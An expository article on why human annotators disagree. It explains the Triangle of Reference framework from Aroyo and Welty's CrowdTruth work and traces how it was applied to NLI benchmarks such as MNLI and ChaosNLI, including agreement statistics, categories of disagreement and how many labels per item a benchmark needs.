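# The Triangle of Reference: why human annotators disagree

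## What is the Triangle of Reference, and where does it come from?

The Triangle of Reference gives three reasons why people who label the same data often give different labels. The material may support more than one reading (input ambiguity), the instructions may not make clear how to label it (guideline underspecification), or the people may differ in what they know, believe or habitually do (annotator background). Lora Aroyo, a computer scientist at VU University Amsterdam, and Chris Welty, a researcher at IBM and later at Google, developed the idea in a series of papers between 2013 and 2015. They worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and borrowed the triangle from a theory of signs that C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards published in 1923.

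### How annotators' answers become a gold label

Many NLP systems learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. These people are called annotators, or in some papers workers or raters. Each unit they label, such as a sentence, a pair of sentences or an image, is an item. Annotators choose from a fixed label set and follow guidelines, which explain what the labels mean and how to apply them. The makers of the dataset then reduce the answers to one gold label per item, which everybody afterwards treats as correct. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes how these labels are used: a system trains on some of the examples, and its developers measure its accuracy on others it has not seen. Bad gold labels can therefore harm both the system's training and the measurement of its accuracy.

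Much of the later work on the triangle concerns natural language inference (NLI). In an NLI item, the annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) gives an example. The premise "John likes Mary" entails "John knows Mary" and contradicts "John doesn't know Mary". If the premise is only "John lives near Mary", then "John knows Mary" is neutral, since neighbours may not have met. But Jayaweera and Dorr point out that John may like Mary from a distance, the way one likes a celebrity, and then "John doesn't know Mary" becomes neutral. The same reading would make "John knows Mary" neutral as well.

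Suppose five annotators label the first pair, and three choose entailment while two choose neutral. Datasets usually take the majority vote, so the pair is recorded as entailment. Its label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label (here 60 per cent and 40 per cent), is not used further. Sometimes a vote has no winner. In the development data of MNLI, a widely used NLI dataset, each item has five annotations, and Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, note that researchers usually discard items on which no more than two annotators agree. Many projects collect far fewer labels per item. According to Aroyo and Welty, the vast majority of examples, often more than 90 per cent, are labelled by only one annotator, and multiple annotators label the small remainder to measure how far they agree.

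That measurement is the usual sign of quality. A raw percentage of matching answers would flatter the annotators, because two people who guess will sometimes match by luck, so researchers correct for chance. The best-known correction is kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators judge 100 sentences and each answer "yes" 90 times. By chance, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the sentences. If they actually agree on 86 sentences, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.22, which most projects would regard as poor despite the 86 per cent agreement.

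### The assumption of a single right answer

Agreement between annotators is a good measure of quality only if every item has a single right answer. *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard* (Aroyo and Welty, 2013) states this assumption and challenges it. Under that assumption, competent annotators who understand the task should find the right answer, so when they differ, either the task is badly defined or someone needs more training. The usual response is to make the guidelines more precise until the differences go away.

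Aroyo and Welty began to doubt this reasoning when they needed gold labels for medical relation extraction. In this task, a system reads a sentence with two highlighted terms and decides what relation the sentence expresses between them, such as that a drug treats a disease or that a disease causes a symptom. The relations came from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine maintains. They first used expert annotators, as was traditional, and needed eight months and ten pages of instructions to bring kappa above 0.60 for just five relations. The experts argued vehemently for rival interpretations, and some of their compromises left nobody very satisfied. Aroyo and Welty began to worry that the demand for agreement was making the task artificial. They had also noticed that the disagreements made little difference to anyone's understanding of the article or news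 story. People seemed comfortable with vague relations, even though formal systems needed precise ones.

So they turned to crowdsourcing, which means paying many people online to do small tasks. They gave crowd workers 300 sentences from Wikipedia's medical articles, with two sentences of overall instructions and a definition and example for each relation. In the final version, a worker could pick any of twelve relations, or "none", or "other". Early trials had already cast doubt on the idea of a single right answer, because two trained expert annotators agreed on only 30 per cent of the sentences they both worked on. Training alone had clearly not produced agreement, though the figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the list of relations still contained near-duplicates such as "treats" and "may treat" at that stage.

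Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is often information, because it can show that a sentence, or the meaning of a relation, is vague or ambiguous. Their 2013 report does not contain the triangle, but it already has two of its corners, the sentence and the relation. The name CrowdTruth came to stand for the general method of collecting many labels for each item and keeping the spread of answers instead of reducing it to a majority vote. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), a later paper on the method, says that majority voting and similar practices produce artificial data that does not reflect the ambiguity of the material.

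### From a theory of signs to a theory of labelling

In *The Meaning of Meaning*, Ogden and Richards wanted to explain how words come to stand for things and why people so often misunderstand each other. They drew a triangle with the thought at the top and the symbol and the referent at the other two corners. The symbol can be a word or a sentence, for example. The referent is whatever a person is thinking of or referring to. They preferred "referent" to "thing" because "thing" suggests a material object.

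The sides of the triangle differ in an important way. The relation between symbol and thought is causal, since a speaker's thought helps to produce the words and the words produce a thought in the hearer. Thought and referent also have a real connection, which may be direct, as when someone looks at a coloured surface, or very indirect, as when someone thinks of Napoleon by way of historians, documents and eyewitnesses. But symbol and referent have no direct connection. The word "dog" is linked to the animals only because people use it to refer to them. Ogden and Richards traced most of the difficulties in thinking about language to the belief that this third side, the base of the triangle, is as real as the others. They also observed, as any annotation project could confirm, that hearers tend to assume at once that a speaker means what they themselves would have meant by the same words,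 and that this assumption usually fails once the subject has any subtlety.

Aroyo and Welty applied the triangle to annotation in their 2015 article. The sentence is the sign, and the worker is the interpreter, who reads the sentence and looks for what it refers to. The possible referents are the relations in the label set, which take their meaning from the medical domain. Other tasks have different signs and different sets of possible answers. If workers name the main colours in an image, for example, the image is the sign and the colours are the referents.

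Every label in a dataset comes from somebody's interpretation of a sentence. Assuming a single right answer amounts to drawing in the base of the triangle, because it treats the gold label as a property of the sentence itself. Two annotators may label the same sentence differently because the sentence is unclear, because the relations are unclear, or because of something about the annotators.

Aroyo and Welty borrowed the triangle loosely. Ogden and Richards had a thought at the top, and Aroyo and Welty have a person. In 1923 a referent could be anything, whereas in medical relation extraction it is an entry on a short, predefined list. Aroyo and Welty also applied the triangle only after they had the measurements it was meant to explain. In *The Three Sides of CrowdTruth* (2014), they were trying to detect careless or dishonest workers, and found that their worker scores improved significantly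 once they took into account the quality of the sentences and of the "target semantics" (the relations). By 2015 they had scores for all three, and observed that these corresponded to the corners of Ogden and Richards's triangle. They therefore first used the triangle to organise measurements, and it only later became a list of causes.

In a related paper, *CrowdTruth Measures for Language Ambiguity*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty argue that a problem at one corner of the triangle affects the scores at the other two, which is why three sets of scores are better than one. A careful worker who happens to receive unclear sentences will disagree with other people more often, and so will look unreliable. A careless worker can make a clear sentence look ambiguous. If two relations overlap, people will disagree about them even when the sentences are clear and the workers careful. A project that scores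 only its workers, as was common in crowdsourcing at the time, is liable to blame them for all of this disagreement.

### One medical example for each corner

Three cases in the 2015 article can be interpreted as fitting the triangle's corners rather neatly, though Aroyo and Welty do not sort them this way. They use the cases to argue against separate "myths" of annotation, including the beliefs that disagreement is bad and that experts are better.

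Two items about antibiotics and typhus illustrate the sentence corner. One reads, "Antibiotics are the first line treatment for indications of typhus," and every annotator chose "treats". The other reports that during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT to control the insects that carry typhus. Here the annotators disagreed, and their answers included both "treats" and "prevents". A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise a shortage of them would be no reason to control the insects. A quicker reader will find no clear relation between the two terms. The comparison is persuasive because the two items share the same highlighted terms, the same kind of choice and the same medical facts, and differ most obviously in how the sentences are written.

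The relation corner is harder to isolate. The example sentence links signs of nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, a disease that hardens the skin and other tissue, to the use of gadolinium agents (contrast dyes for medical scans) in patients with severe renal failure. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and Aroyo and Welty regard both as reasonable. "Cause" means that one thing is strictly sufficient for the other, while "side effect" means that a condition may arise from a drug, yet most experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty suggest one might even say that "cause" includes "side effect" and that nobody was disagreeing. The two are easy to confuse, and even the instructions from the 2013 experiments use "the use of antidepressants *causes* dryness in the eyes" as the example of "side effect".

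Better definitions sometimes solved this. In an early trial, the crowd used the relation "diagnose" in a lay sense, whereas for experts it covers a drug or test that confirms a disease. Aroyo and Welty added short definitions and examples, and the crowd's answers then matched the experts'. They were much less hopeful that definitions would help people tell "cause" from "side effect". People varied in how well they understood the distinction in principle, but both experts and lay people failed to apply it to actual sentences. Aroyo and Welty suspected that the distinction exists in the medical database but rarely appears in the way people write.

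The example for the annotator corner is a sentence that credits a physician with being the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, the joint damage that comes with repeated bleeding. The sentence does not mention what the relationship is. Medical experts nevertheless labelled it "causes", because they knew that haemophilia causes the joint disease. The crowd workers, who mostly lacked this knowledge and had little to go on except the words, marked no relation. The lay answer is more useful for a system that has to learn how sentences express relations, because a label based on outside knowledge teaches the system to find a causal statement where there is none.

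Aroyo and Welty treat this as a general tendency among the experts, who were far more likely than non-experts to see a relation that the sentence did not express if they knew it to be true. In the original expert task, however, the annotators saw the relation that UMLS recorded for the two terms and answered yes or no. According to the 2013 report, this biased them towards "yes" even when the sentence gave no support. The experts' readiness to find relations may therefore have come partly from how the question was asked, as well as from their training. The example also does not show that lay annotators are better in general. When two other experts judged the final results, average accuracy over the relations was 0.81 for the crowd and 0.79 for the expert annotators. The experts did much worse on the vague relation "associated with" (0.31 against 0.87), but rather better on several others,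 including "diagnose" and "symptom".

These examples show that the number of defensible answers varies from item to item, which is enough to undermine a procedure that allows exactly one label for each. They do not establish the stronger claim with which Aroyo and Welty open the article, that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and has most to do with consensus. The typhus pair even counts against that claim, because nobody disputed the answer to one of its two sentences.

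### How the corners changed their names

Later researchers kept the triangle but changed what its corners represent. Jiang and de Marneffe used it in 2022 to organise ten categories of disagreement in NLI under three headings. Jayaweera and Dorr adopted those headings with small changes. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applied the triangle to subjective tasks more broadly, such as hate speech detection.

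| Work | Year | Sign | Referent | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroyo and Welty | 2015 | sentence | set of possible relations | worker |
| Jiang and de Marneffe | 2022 | uncertainty in sentence meaning | underspecification of the guidelines | annotator behaviour |
| Jayaweera and Dorr | 2025 | ambiguity in the input content | unclear annotation guidelines | differences in background knowledge or task understanding |
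| Khurana and colleagues | 2026 | input ambiguity | task ambiguity | annotator attitude |

The sign corner has changed least. The broader term "input" has replaced "sentence" so that the framework can cover other material, and the newer names describe a defect rather than a component.

Researchers now write about the interpreter corner differently. In the 2015 article, disagreement that points to the worker means that "the worker is not doing a good job". The worker scores are meant to catch people who consistently disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with anyone else either. Jiang and de Marneffe look instead for systematic habits that many annotators share. Khurana and colleagues go further and argue that an annotator's demographic group, emotional state and experience can lead to different judgments that are all valid. Researchers now call such legitimate differences human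 label variation, and distinguish them from annotation error, which is a label given for an invalid reason such as inattention or a misread instruction. The haemophilia example shows that Aroyo and Welty knew that background matters, but they built their scores mainly to find bad workers.

The largest change is at the referent corner. Aroyo and Welty put the meaning of the labels there (what "cause" is, what "side effect" is, and whether the two differ). From 2022 onwards, papers put the guidelines there instead. Jiang and de Marneffe make this change within a few lines. They first name the sentences, the labels and the annotators as the places where differences can start, then remark that the guidelines define how annotators produce labels, and from then on they treat underspecified guidelines as the source of disagreement. This had some precedent in Aroyo's own group, where Inel, Khamkham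 and colleagues wrote in *CrowdTruth* (2014) that disagreement can provide information about the task, the annotation unit or the worker. "Task" is broad enough to include both the labels and the instructions.

The change makes good sense for NLI, because the meaning of its three labels is hard to separate from the instructions for using them. Logicians have a strict notion of entailment, but NLI uses a looser one, based on what a reasonable, attentive and informed person would infer from a text, and the guidelines have to settle how loose it should be. The UMLS relations, by contrast, exist independently of any annotation project, so one can ask whether two of them differ without looking at what the annotators had to read.

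In other tasks the two differ, and then it matters which of them the corner contains. Khurana and colleagues illustrate task ambiguity with a text that begins "Berlin decided". An annotator marking names could label "Berlin" as a location or an organisation. Both labels are clear enough, and one more line in the guidelines, a rule for city names that stand for governments, would settle the choice. The gadolinium sentence is different because definitions of "cause" and "side effect" already existed, and experts still could not choose between them. A further rule might force everyone to give the same answer, but it would not make it any clearer which relation the sentence expresses.

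The two views also suggest different remedies. Jayaweera and Dorr regard guideline problems as flaws in task design that clearer instructions can usually fix, so they focus mostly on ambiguity in the text. Aroyo and Welty had come to distrust detailed guidelines, and thought that some label sets require distinctions that people don't make in ordinary language. If they are right about "cause" and "side effect", the remedy is to change the label set or to stop expecting people to agree on it.

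The familiar claim that disagreement has three sources, the input, the guidelines and the annotators, is a later reading of the 2015 article, although Jayaweera and Dorr, and Khurana and colleagues, both credit the article with a version of it. In the closest passage, Aroyo and Welty remark that disagreement can indicate an ambiguous or vague sentence, an ambiguous or vague relation, or a worker who is doing badly. They mostly discuss guidelines as a way to reduce disagreement, which they thought did more harm than the disagreement itself.

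## How does the triangle map onto the making of a benchmark?

A benchmark is a dataset that researchers use to compare models. Its makers usually follow the same steps: they choose items, fix the label set and guidelines, recruit annotators, collect labels, reduce the labels to one gold label per item, drop the items without one, and score models on the rest. Jayaweera and Dorr write that the triangle "maps directly onto annotation workflows in NLI benchmarks". This is true of the first three steps, each of which settles something about one corner. Collecting labels then mixes the three sources of disagreement in the same label counts, and the later steps mostly make them harder to see.

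MNLI is a good dataset to follow because its makers described their procedure in detail and other researchers later collected 100 more labels each for some of its items. Jiang and de Marneffe open their 2022 study with an MNLI item. Its premise is a transcript of someone discussing a venue, possibly a stadium. The speaker complains that "it's not large enough", but adds that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there" once. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three annotators chose entailment, two chose contradiction and none chose neutral. Those who chose entailment probably followed the speaker, who finds the place too small. Those who chose contradiction probably went by the number, since 40,000 is a lot of people.

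### Choosing the items and their context

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took MNLI's premises from ten sources of American English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. They wanted more variety than in SNLI, an earlier NLI dataset whose premises are all image captions. Annotators were unanimous on 58.2 per cent of the MNLI items that several people labelled, against 58.3 per cent for SNLI, although more varied language might be expected to bring more input ambiguity.

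Annotators saw each premise without the surrounding text or conversation. Jiang and de Marneffe call this set-up somewhat artificial, because readers often need context to know who or what a sentence is about, what time it refers to, or what a word like "many" is relative to. In the stadium conversation, the other speaker probably knew which place was meant, so some of the item's ambiguity comes from removing the premise from its conversation. Jiang and de Marneffe leave the question of whether more context would improve agreement to future work.

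Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Williams and colleagues showed a worker each premise and asked for three new sentences: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. A worker therefore wrote "It doesn't hold many people" with one of the three labels in mind. An annotator's habits can enter a dataset before labelling begins.

### Fixing the label set and guidelines

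The same three descriptions served as definitions of the labels. Williams and colleagues wrote five versions of the prompt to suit different genres, tested them in a pilot, and added pages of frequently asked questions with more examples. Workers were to use only the description in front of them and "what you know about the world". That instruction suits NLI's loose notion of entailment, but it also encourages annotators to draw on their own background.

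No guidelines could fix how many people count as "many" in every setting, but other gaps are easier to close. For example, Jiang and de Marneffe point out that NLI guidelines do not specify the time at which annotators should judge a hypothesis. Khurana and colleagues note that ambiguity in the task affects labels across many items, whereas the other two sources of disagreement mainly affect individual items. A missing rule can therefore split annotators in the same way on many items.

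The label set also hides some disagreement, because each annotator has to pick exactly one label. An annotator who finds both readings of the stadium item reasonable cannot record that, so the doubt is visible only if other annotators happen to choose a different label.

### Recruiting and training the annotators

Williams and colleagues hired 387 workers through an online platform and never had identifying or demographic information about them, so nobody can check whether workers who follow baseball judged the stadium item differently from those who don't.

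Such gaps in reporting are common. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The model matched a human-checked reference set about as well as human coders matched each other. Papers often reported how annotators were recruited and how much they labelled, but often left out their training, language proficiency and demographics, as well as agreement values and how disagreements were settled. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven, and was especially thin in studies that use human judgments to evaluate models.

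Training can reduce differences between annotators before they show up in the labels. Williams and colleagues labelled one per cent of the validation items themselves and paid workers a dollar each time their label matched. This rewards careful reading, which should reduce annotation error. It also gives workers a reason to choose the label they think the researchers would choose, even when they read the sentence differently.

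### From five labels to one

Each of MNLI's 392,702 training items has a single label, the one its writer had in mind. Four more workers labelled each of the 20,000 development items and 20,000 test items, so only those items have five labels. Disagreement therefore could not be detected in about 91 per cent of the dataset.

On 5.6 per cent of the checked items, the majority chose a different label from the writer's, and on another 1.8 per cent no label received three votes. If the training items resemble the checked ones, there are roughly 29,000 unidentified items among them on which a majority would not have chosen the writer's label.

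Checked items needed only three matching votes to receive a gold label. The stadium item therefore counts as entailment, as it would if all five annotators had agreed. About 40 per cent of the checked items have a gold label that at least one annotator did not choose. A vote against the majority may come from any corner of the triangle or from a moment's inattention, but the gold label is the same whatever the cause. Williams and colleagues also published the individual labels, which show how the votes were split.

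Williams and colleagues recommended discarding MNLI items without a majority label, a custom that came from SNLI. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced SNLI, reports that about 2 per cent of the dataset's checked items had no majority. *Lost in Inference* (2024), which evaluates large language models on both datasets, still leaves these items out. This removes few items, but they are among the most contested. The stadium item counts as much as any other, but it would have no gold label if one of the three people who chose entailment had chosen neutral instead.

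### From five labels to a hundred

With five labels, it is hard to tell a sentence that divides people from one that happened to reach two unusual readers. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) addressed this by collecting 100 new labels per item for a dataset called ChaosNLI. Its MNLI part consists of 1,599 development items on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed.

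They could not use agreement to detect careless workers, because they wanted to measure disagreement. Instead they used items on which more than 95 per cent of an earlier group had chosen the same label. Each worker had to label five of these correctly before starting, and 39.9 per cent of candidates failed. Those who passed then did ten to twelve training items, with corrections. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and workers lost access if their accuracy on these fell below 75 per cent or they made four mistakes in a row. These rules removed another 14.1 per cent. The result should contain much less annotation error than MNLI, though the corrections may also have taught people a shared way of answering. Workers still spent a median of only about 13 seconds on each MNLI item.

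The new majority label differed from the old gold label on 31.8 per cent of the 1,599 items. In one, a man sees someone's hands "cocking back a pair of dragon-hammered pistols", and the hypothesis is that he had spotted this person preparing to fire. The original five annotators had favoured neutral by three votes to two, but 94 of the 100 new annotators chose entailment, so the original split was mostly an accident of who labelled the item. Other items stayed divided, including one about a woman at a bar that got 56 votes for contradiction and 44 for neutral.

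The larger number of labels only partly explains why the majorities changed. The new workers also had more training, their instructions described neutral as "neither" instead of "might be correct", and one of the five original labels had come from the person who wrote the hypothesis. Even when Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels for each of 200 MNLI items from a separate group, the two 100-label majorities matched on only 86 per cent of the items, though the label distributions were very close. When an item divides people almost evenly, a few votes can change its gold label while barely changing the distribution.

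Items with a clear majority can hide disagreement too. Nie and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which for label shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and about 1.58 if the three labels are equally common. The stadium item, with shares of 0.6, 0 and 0.4, has an entropy of 0.97. A pilot collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, roughly what a 95 to 5 split would give. For the SNLI items on which three of the five votes matched, the average was 0.80.

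### What happens to a model's score

Accuracy, the usual score, is the share of items on which a model's top answer matches the gold label. Suppose model X gives entailment 100 per cent on the stadium item. Model Y gives entailment 60 per cent and contradiction 40 per cent, the same split as the annotators. Model Z gives entailment 45 per cent and contradiction 55 per cent. X and Y score a full point and Z scores nothing, but Z is 15 percentage points away from the annotators on each label, while X is 40 points away.

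Nie and colleagues showed that many of the errors of real models occur on items that people disagree about. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and several other models that were among the strongest in 2020. Accuracy was about 90 per cent on the items with the most human agreement and about 50 per cent on those with the least. They doubted that it was useful to keep comparing models on the low-agreement items by their majority labels.

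The old gold labels also hid a difference between models and people. The best model, RoBERTa-large, matched the original gold label on 67 per cent of the 1,599 MNLI items. The majority of a new group of 100 people matched it on 66 per cent of the smaller sample, so the model seemed to perform at human level. Against the new majority labels, however, the model scored 64 per cent and the people scored 86 per cent.

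Comparing a model's whole distribution with the human one would treat models X, Y and Z more fairly than accuracy does. On the MNLI items, however, none of the models Nie and colleagues tested came closer to the human distribution, by their main measure, than a guess that gave each label a probability of one third. This is hardly surprising, because the models were trained to predict single labels.

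### Sorting the disagreements by corner

ChaosNLI measures how much people disagree but doesn't explain why. Jiang and de Marneffe took 450 of its MNLI items, added 60 MNLI items that had no majority label, and looked for the reason people disagreed on each one. One annotator devised categories of reasons while working through the first 400 items, starting with those that had the highest and lowest agreement, and then trained a second annotator. The two, who both had graduate training in linguistics, labelled the other 50 ChaosNLI items and the 60 without a majority, and needed no new categories. The items without a majority, which standard evaluations discard, seem to divide people for the same kinds of reasons as the rest.

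An item could belong to several categories, so simple kappa would not do as a measure of agreement. Jiang and de Marneffe used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the average disagreement between the two annotators, and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. The scale reads like kappa's, but alpha also allows for partial disagreement, provided one can state how far apart two answers are. For sets of categories, the MASI distance does this:

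distance = 1 − J × M

J is the number of categories the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap without either containing the other, and 0 if they share no categories. If one annotator chooses "lexical" and the other chooses both "lexical" and "probabilistic enrichment", J is 1/2 and M is 2/3, so the distance is 2/3.

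Alpha was 0.69 on the 110 shared items, a moderate result just above the 0.667 that Krippendorff suggested as a minimum for tentative conclusions. Jiang and de Marneffe then settled disagreements in much the usual way, by keeping only the categories that both annotators had chosen. This left just four items with no category, and these needed discussion. The frequencies also rest largely on the judgment of one person, who classified the first 400 items before the other annotator joined.

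The table lists the ten categories. The last column shows the percentage of items in each category on which at least 80 of the 100 ChaosNLI workers still chose the same label.

| Corner | Category | What divides annotators | Items | At least 80 votes for one label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Lexical | what a word means or covers | 124 | 17.7 |
| Input | Implicature | something the premise suggests without stating it | 24 | 12.5 |
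| Input | Presupposition | something the premise takes for granted | 12 | 0.0 |
| Input | Probabilistic enrichment | an inference that is likely but not certain | 165 | 13.3 |
| Input | Imperfection | typing errors or fragments | 22 | 22.7 |
| Guidelines | Coreference | whether both sentences concern the same thing | 75 | 14.7 |
| Guidelines | Temporal reference | which time the hypothesis refers to | 12 | 25.0 |
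| Guidelines | Interrogative hypothesis | a hypothesis in the form of a question | 15 | 20.0 |
| Annotators | Accommodating minimally added content | whether to overlook a small addition | 51 | 25.5 |
| Annotators | High overlap | similar wording that makes entailment tempting | 8 | 0.0 |

Added up by corner, these totals come to 347 assignments to the input (68 per cent), 102 to the guidelines (20 per cent) and 59 to the annotators (12 per cent), though Jiang and de Marneffe do not give these sums. The percentages are shares of assignments, not of items, because some items count more than once. The totals appear to cover only the 450 ChaosNLI items, since the last column requires 100 labels. Overlap between the corners was rare in the first round, when 58 of the 389 classified items had more than one category but only 21 had categories from different corners.

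The percentages describe only items on which the original annotators split three to two or three to one to one. Such items make up about 16 per cent of the development set the sample came from, so the percentages do not describe MNLI as a whole. Assigning an item to a category does not guarantee that annotators will disagree on it, as the last column shows. For 11 of the first 400 items, neither annotator found a reason for disagreement, and on average 84 of the 100 new workers agreed on the label. The original split on those items was probably due to chance or error.

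The input's large share also depends on assigning it probabilistic enrichment, the biggest category. In Jiang and de Marneffe's example, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. Asked whether Sir James thinks it absurd, 63 of the 100 workers chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. The nod is ambiguous, which is a reason to attribute the disagreement to the input. But workers may also agree that Sir James probably concurs and disagree about whether "probably" is enough for "definitely correct", in which case the disagreement comes from the guidelines. If the whole category were assigned to the guidelines, the input's share would fall to 36 per cent and the guidelines' would rise to 53.

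### How many annotators does an item need?

Jiang and de Marneffe note that collecting several labels per item may be prohibitively expensive on a large scale. Researchers, often including Chris Welty, have therefore recently studied how to divide a fixed number of labels between more items and more annotators per item. They want model comparisons to be reproducible, so that a second team with new items and annotators would find the same model to be better.

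Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this by simulation in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*. They fitted probability distributions to real labels and used them to generate artificial ones for a group of people and two models. Model A answered as the people did, and model B was a slightly distorted copy, so A was better by design. They then tested how often a comparison would detect this at the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, which means that equally good models would produce a difference that large less than 5 per cent of the time. For many common metrics, five to ten labels per item were not enough. With 1,000 items, the comparison needed at least 25 annotators per item when the metric was the average gap between a model's mean answer and the human mean.

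*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) found that tasks in which annotators choose among categories can need fewer labels. For every dataset tested, 1,000 labels or fewer in total were enough for at least one metric, though almost always with more than ten labels per item. The best way to divide the labels between more items and more annotators per item depends on the metric. A team that scores models against the majority vote generally does better with more items, while a team that cares about the range of opinion needs more annotators for each item (Korn and Welty, 2026, *Building better AI benchmarks*).

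By that standard, MNLI's many items with five labels each suit the accuracy score it was meant for, and ChaosNLI's design suits a comparison of distributions. The exact numbers may not carry over to NLI, because the datasets in these studies concern toxicity, offensiveness, chatbot safety and tweets about jobs. A reproducible result can also be consistently wrong. Homan and colleagues point out that their tests do not detect a biased sample, and more labels from an unrepresentative group would not correct the bias.

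These simulations also treated every label as independent, although most annotators label many items. Somebody who is quick to call a comment toxic will do so throughout, and adding items does not average this out if the same person labels them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling real annotators along with their labels. In one dataset, everyone in a group of annotators had labelled the same batch of 20 social media comments. When the simulation preserved those batches, the number of labels needed to tell two models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. In another dataset, where all 123 annotators had rated all 350 chatbot conversations, 5,000 labels were enough to separate the models by accuracy if 30 per cent of model B's answers were distorted, but even 50,000 were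 not enough if 20 per cent were.

Annotator background thus makes a benchmark less reliable than you would expect from the number of labels. To measure the effect, researchers need to know which labels came from the same person. The fields that Williams and colleagues list for MNLI identify the sentence pair and the prompt, but not the annotator.

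## When does the input cause the disagreement?

An ambiguous item can divide annotators only if its different readings lead to different labels. This condition matters because many sentences have far more readings than anyone notices. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a count from one collection of parsed text in which one sentence in twenty had at least 650,000 possible analyses, mostly because words like "every" and "some" can combine in many ways. The paper therefore treats an NLI item as ambiguous only if the choice of reading changes the label.

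Jiang and de Marneffe attributed most of the reasons for disagreement in their MNLI sample to the input. These reasons fall into the five subtypes below. The vote counts are from ChaosNLI.

### Five ways a sentence can divide readers

In lexical cases, the label depends on what a word means or covers. In one item, the premise is that technological advances generally come in waves, and the hypothesis is "Advances in electronics come in waves." Of the 100 workers, 82 chose entailment, 17 neutral and one contradiction. Electronics is only one kind of technology, so a strict reader can doubt that it follows the general pattern. Sometimes a word leaves out a detail rather than having two meanings. "Then he sobered" suggests that he was drunk, but he could have been sobering up from another drug. Jiang and de Marneffe found it so hard to separate double meanings from missing details that they put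 both in one category.

An implicature is something a sentence suggests without stating, and a speaker can take it back without contradiction. In one item, the premise is that "some of the most authentic" papyrus is on sale at the Pharaonic Village in Cairo, and the hypothesis is that the village is the only place to buy authentic papyrus. If "some" means "some but not all", other places must sell it too, and the hypothesis contradicts the premise. But "some" is compatible with "all", as in "Some students came. In fact, all came", and on that reading the label is neutral. The item clearly divided people. The published counts are 41 for contradiction, 39 for neutral and 2 for entailment, though there must be a misprint, because they add up to 82.

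A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. The question "What changed?" presupposes that something did, so "Nothing changed" can look like a contradiction, and 20 workers labelled it as one. Another 76 chose neutral, presumably because a question doesn't state anything, and 4 chose entailment.

In probabilistic enrichment, readers add a conclusion that is likely but not certain. Sir James's nod is an example, with 63 votes for entailment and 35 for neutral. Imperfection, the last subtype, covers typing errors and fragments. In one item, the premise is "profit rather" and the hypothesis is "Our profit has not been good." For this item, 90 workers chose neutral, 7 chose contradiction and 3 chose entailment.

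An item can belong to several subtypes, and even to more than one corner of the triangle. According to one premise, a park opened in 1935 and received Corbett's name after India became independent. The hypothesis, "The park used to be named after Corbett," got 36 votes for entailment, 34 for neutral and 30 for contradiction. "Used to" suggests that the park has since lost the name, which the premise doesn't support. The label also depends on the time at which one judges the hypothesis, which Jiang and de Marneffe count as a gap in the guidelines.

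### Ambiguous items that people agree on

Ambiguity does not always produce disagreement. As the table in the previous section showed, at least 80 of the 100 workers agreed on 18 per cent of the lexical items and 13 per cent of the probabilistic ones. In the electronics item, for example, most workers counted electronics as technology, although the stricter reading is defensible. The "profit rather" item also reached this level of agreement, probably because a fragment gives readers little to infer from.

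These shares may well be too low for ordinary text, because ChaosNLI leaves out ambiguous sentences that all the original annotators read the same way. Jayaweera and Dorr also note that people can choose the same label for different reasons. A unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that a sentence has only one meaning, and a program that learns to predict disagreement will miss some of the ambiguity.

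### One split vote, two explanations

Suppose an item gets 60 votes for one label and 40 for another. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that this can happen in two ways. Everyone may understand the sentence the same way but be unsure whether the hypothesis is true, as with Sir James's nod. Or two groups may read the sentence differently, and people within each group may be quite certain.

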